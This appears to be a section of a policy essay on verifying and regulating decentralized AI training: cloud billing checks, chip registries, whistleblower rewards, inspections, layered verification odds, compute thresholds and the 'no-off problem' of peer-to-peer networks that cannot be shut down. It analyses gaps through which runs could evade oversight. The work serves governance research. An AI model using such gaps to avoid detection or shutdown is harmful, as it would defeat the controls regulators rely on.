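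Harned notes that SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, used the order's figures for speed and capacity without requiring a single data center. Dropping that condition would help with multi-site training, where one company owns all the sites. It would help less with a network of independent operators on ordinary internet connections, which are hundreds of times slower than the order's 100 gigabits per second. A register of planned training runs would suit such networks better than a register of clusters, because the coordinator chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts. The EU's notification duty already works somewhat like this, though only for runs that will cross 10^25 FLOP.

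### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how many hours, and how much power and bandwidth they use. Ansari thinks these billing records can already be used for oversight. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that a cloud company issue a warning when a customer's chip-hours reach a set fraction of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. In one set of tests, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the customers in those tests weren't trying to mislead anyone, and accuracy falls when several cloud companies host parts of the same run.

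A customer that rented eight B200s for the whole 86-day Covenant-72B run would have been accurately billed for about 16,500 chip-hours, but the bill would not have linked that customer to the other operators. Kryś and colleagues therefore think cloud companies would have to share information to recognize a run divided among them.

Cloud bills are more useful when the coordinator names its operators. A regulator can then ask the cloud companies to confirm how many chip-hours the operators rented, and multiply these by the chips' top speed to get an upper limit on the compute used in the rented part of the run. An operator that owns its machines has no such bill, so the regulator would need purchase or electricity records instead.

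Executive Order 14110 called for US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024. In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks was too slow to deal with divided training runs. Ansari still described them as a near-term option in April 2026. Coordinating many companies across different countries is harder than identifying one company's customers.

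### Chip registries and location checks

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier follow random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction, checking who owns each chip and where it is. Small users could be exempt. Sampling works well when many chips are missing. If one chip in a thousand were missing from its registered location, 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

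The register would have to be large. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, while the largest data centers held about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues also propose chips that automatically report their location, but caution that such methods may need more research.

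A regulator could use a register and location checks to confirm that an operator has the machines it claims, but neither shows which model a chip is training. To count the FLOP, the regulator would need a meter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, so they lack the tamper protection a regulator would need.

Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began in late 2026, enough chips would have them sometime between 2032 and 2034. Even then, a meter would give a chip's total, and someone would still have to link that total to a particular model.

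Registers of data-center chips would also miss consumer hardware. More than half of the nodes in Pluralis-8B were gaming cards. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that if networks of thousands of consumer devices became highly effective, they would undermine all the chip-based methods.

US export controls are the nearest existing measure. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* describes a May 2025 policy under which an exporter may need a license if it knows that its chips will train AI models. Business Today's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026) reports that a draft rule on chip exports followed in February 2026, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March without giving a reason. According to a Fudan University analysis, leaked details suggest that the draft sorted buyers by purchase size, with the lowest tier for fewer than 1,000 of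 Nvidia's GB300 chips. A rule like this focuses on large buyers, but an operator in Covenant-72B needed only eight chips. Ansari adds that export controls alone don't let authorities check how buyers use chips after the sale.

### Whistleblowers and inspectors

Whistleblower programs don't depend on where the hardware is. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report violations 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. After three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds, the bank paid $415 million and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

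A similar program for AI compute would be less generous under current fines. Under California's maximum of $1 million per violation, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000. If the coordinator had less than $500 million in revenue, the state AI laws would impose no fine, so there would be no reward. Under the EU's maximum for a small company, €15 million, the reward would be €1.5 million to €4.5 million. A government that wanted insiders to report on small coordinators would have to fund the rewards separately.

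Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowing to remain effective against dispersed training because such training involves many people. Conventional projects also involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, while Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants. The operators in a dispersed project may also know less than a laboratory's employees. Many would not know how many tokens the others processed, and some would have only part of the model. The coordinator's staff would be the best witnesses, but there may be very few of them. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of such staff could fall further as AI takes over more engineering work.

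Inspectors can interview a developer's staff and examine its documents, code and training records. Wasil and colleagues distinguish these visits from inspections of data centers and chip factories. To choose sites, inspectors could use satellite images, heat measurements and electricity data, all of which are most useful for large facilities. Inspectors can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms.

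For a dispersed run, it would make more sense for inspectors to visit the coordinator than to look for large buildings. They could compare the coordinator's schedule and payments with the records of a random sample of operators. Jurisdiction would be a problem, because inspectors generally need the consent of each country they visit and a run can span several. INTELLECT-1, for example, used servers on three continents.

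Existing law only partly helps a regulator verify the total compute. The European Commission's right to test models and the audits that Illinois will require of large developers both focus on the developer, not on a network of operators.

### How the layers combine

Baker and colleagues group their verification methods into six layers. Three involve hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. Each layer is supposed to cover the whole job, from checking declared work to finding undeclared clusters.

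For declared training, the hardware layers would let a verifier compare what the chips did with what the developer claimed. The verifier might rerun random parts of the training on trusted machines, then use power readings to check that the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' activity. This would catch a developer that described one training run correctly but left out another on the same machines. In Covenant-72B, outsiders could read the updates operators exchanged, so part of the evidence was available without special devices, but they couldn't see what happened inside each operator's server.

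A verification system is only as reliable as its weakest part. If it has a 90% chance of exposing a false declaration but a 30% chance of finding an undeclared cluster, someone who declares nothing has only a 30% chance of being caught. Adding independent layers improves the chance of detection. If each layer had a 30% chance of finding the cluster, two together would have a 51% chance, and six would have an 88% chance.

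Dispersal weakens this calculation because the three hardware layers all assume that the chips are data-center chips in known places. In a network of consumer machines, all three could fail together. The remaining three would together have a 66% chance in this example, if they were independent. These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones. Baker and colleagues say that people could get around the hardware layers until substantial research and development has been done, and that the reliability of the personnel layers is unclear.

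The proposal by Baker and colleagues also has a lower limit. It applies only when a single entity controls and uses thousands of high-end chips for months, even if the chips are in many places. Covenant-72B was far too small to qualify. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would need about 2,300 B200s, which is enough chips, but it is unclear whether a coordinator controls chips that belong to 290 independent operators. Lowering the limit far enough to include volunteers would mean monitoring people's home computers, an intrusion that the proposal is designed to avoid.

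### Do compute thresholds survive?

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that decentralized training adds to problems compute thresholds already had. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. If legislators raise it, they miss models that have become capable with less compute. Ball notes that eighteen months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on important tests. Dividing a run among sites also makes its size harder to see. Ball thinks training on millions of personal devices is unlikely, and he isn't very worried that leading companies would hide their runs. He is more concerned about other developers and about laws meant to last.

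Much of this is convincing, but the argument about divided runs applies more to detection than to the duty itself. Income tax also depends on people declaring what they earn, and only some of them are audited. But tax offices can check declarations against reports from employers and banks. Without similar records from cloud companies or operators, a threshold could burden honest developers and miss dishonest ones. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) uses a simulation to suggest that dispersed clusters could exceed existing thresholds at added cost, though the simulation extrapolates far beyond tested runs.

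Kryś and colleagues agree that decentralized training is harder to detect and shut down, but they expect compute to remain important. Synchronizing less often reduces communication but not computation, so the developers with the most chips keep their advantage. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralized networks discover. The most advanced chips are too expensive for most people, and fast memory often makes up nearly half their cost. Kryś and colleagues therefore think export controls will still matter, and suggest that governments look more closely at memory and at the equipment that connects chips within a server.

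That is a good case for controlling chips, but it doesn't solve the problem of verifying one model's total training compute. Export controls can limit how many chips a country has without showing what anyone trained on them. Large companies' advantage also matters less at a fixed threshold than at the frontier. Using 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $35 million, which is a lot for volunteers but not for a well-funded startup.

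Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that decentralized developers will gather enough compute for it this decade. Decentralized runs have grown faster than frontier runs since 2020, but they are still so much smaller that they would not catch up before 2030 even if that pace continued, and it may not. If so, the most capable models would continue to come from large data centers that governments can find.

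However, the legal thresholds stay fixed as frontier models grow, unless someone changes them. Even at the slowest growth rate calculated earlier, a decentralized run would pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models governments can regulate by watching large data centers. If the European Commission kept raising its threshold in line with frontier models, most decentralized runs would stay below it, but so would many models that count as high-risk today.

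### The no-off problem

Some critics worry more about stopping a run than about measuring it. Alexander Long called this the "no-off problem" in his 2024 paper on protocol learning. Kryś and colleagues explain how it could arise in a fully peer-to-peer network, where machines coordinate directly with one another. If one machine fails, the others reorganize and continue, and a replacement can get the model and its instructions from any of them, so an order to a single company would not stop the training. Kryś and colleagues add that people working on decentralized AI recognize the problem but have no clear solution.

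Publishing a model's parameters creates a milder version of the same problem. Nobody can recall every copy, but running a powerful model for many users still takes specialized chips, usually in large data centers where authorities can intervene. A peer-to-peer network that ran the finished model as well as training it would remove that option. A published design and a complete public ledger might let anyone calculate the network's compute, but that wouldn't help much because nobody could switch the network off.

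The best reply is that every public run had someone who could stop it, or at least make it very hard to continue. Pluralis and Prime Intellect ran essential machines themselves, and Covenant AI's operators depended on payments. But some developers say they aim for full decentralization, so this reply may not hold for future networks.

Baker and colleagues discuss chips that stop working properly unless they regularly receive permission to continue. These could restore an off switch even without a coordinator, but whoever granted permission would have great power over other people's computers. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce that risk. The chips would also need much better security than current ones. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each, and the gaming cards in a volunteer network would still have no such switch.
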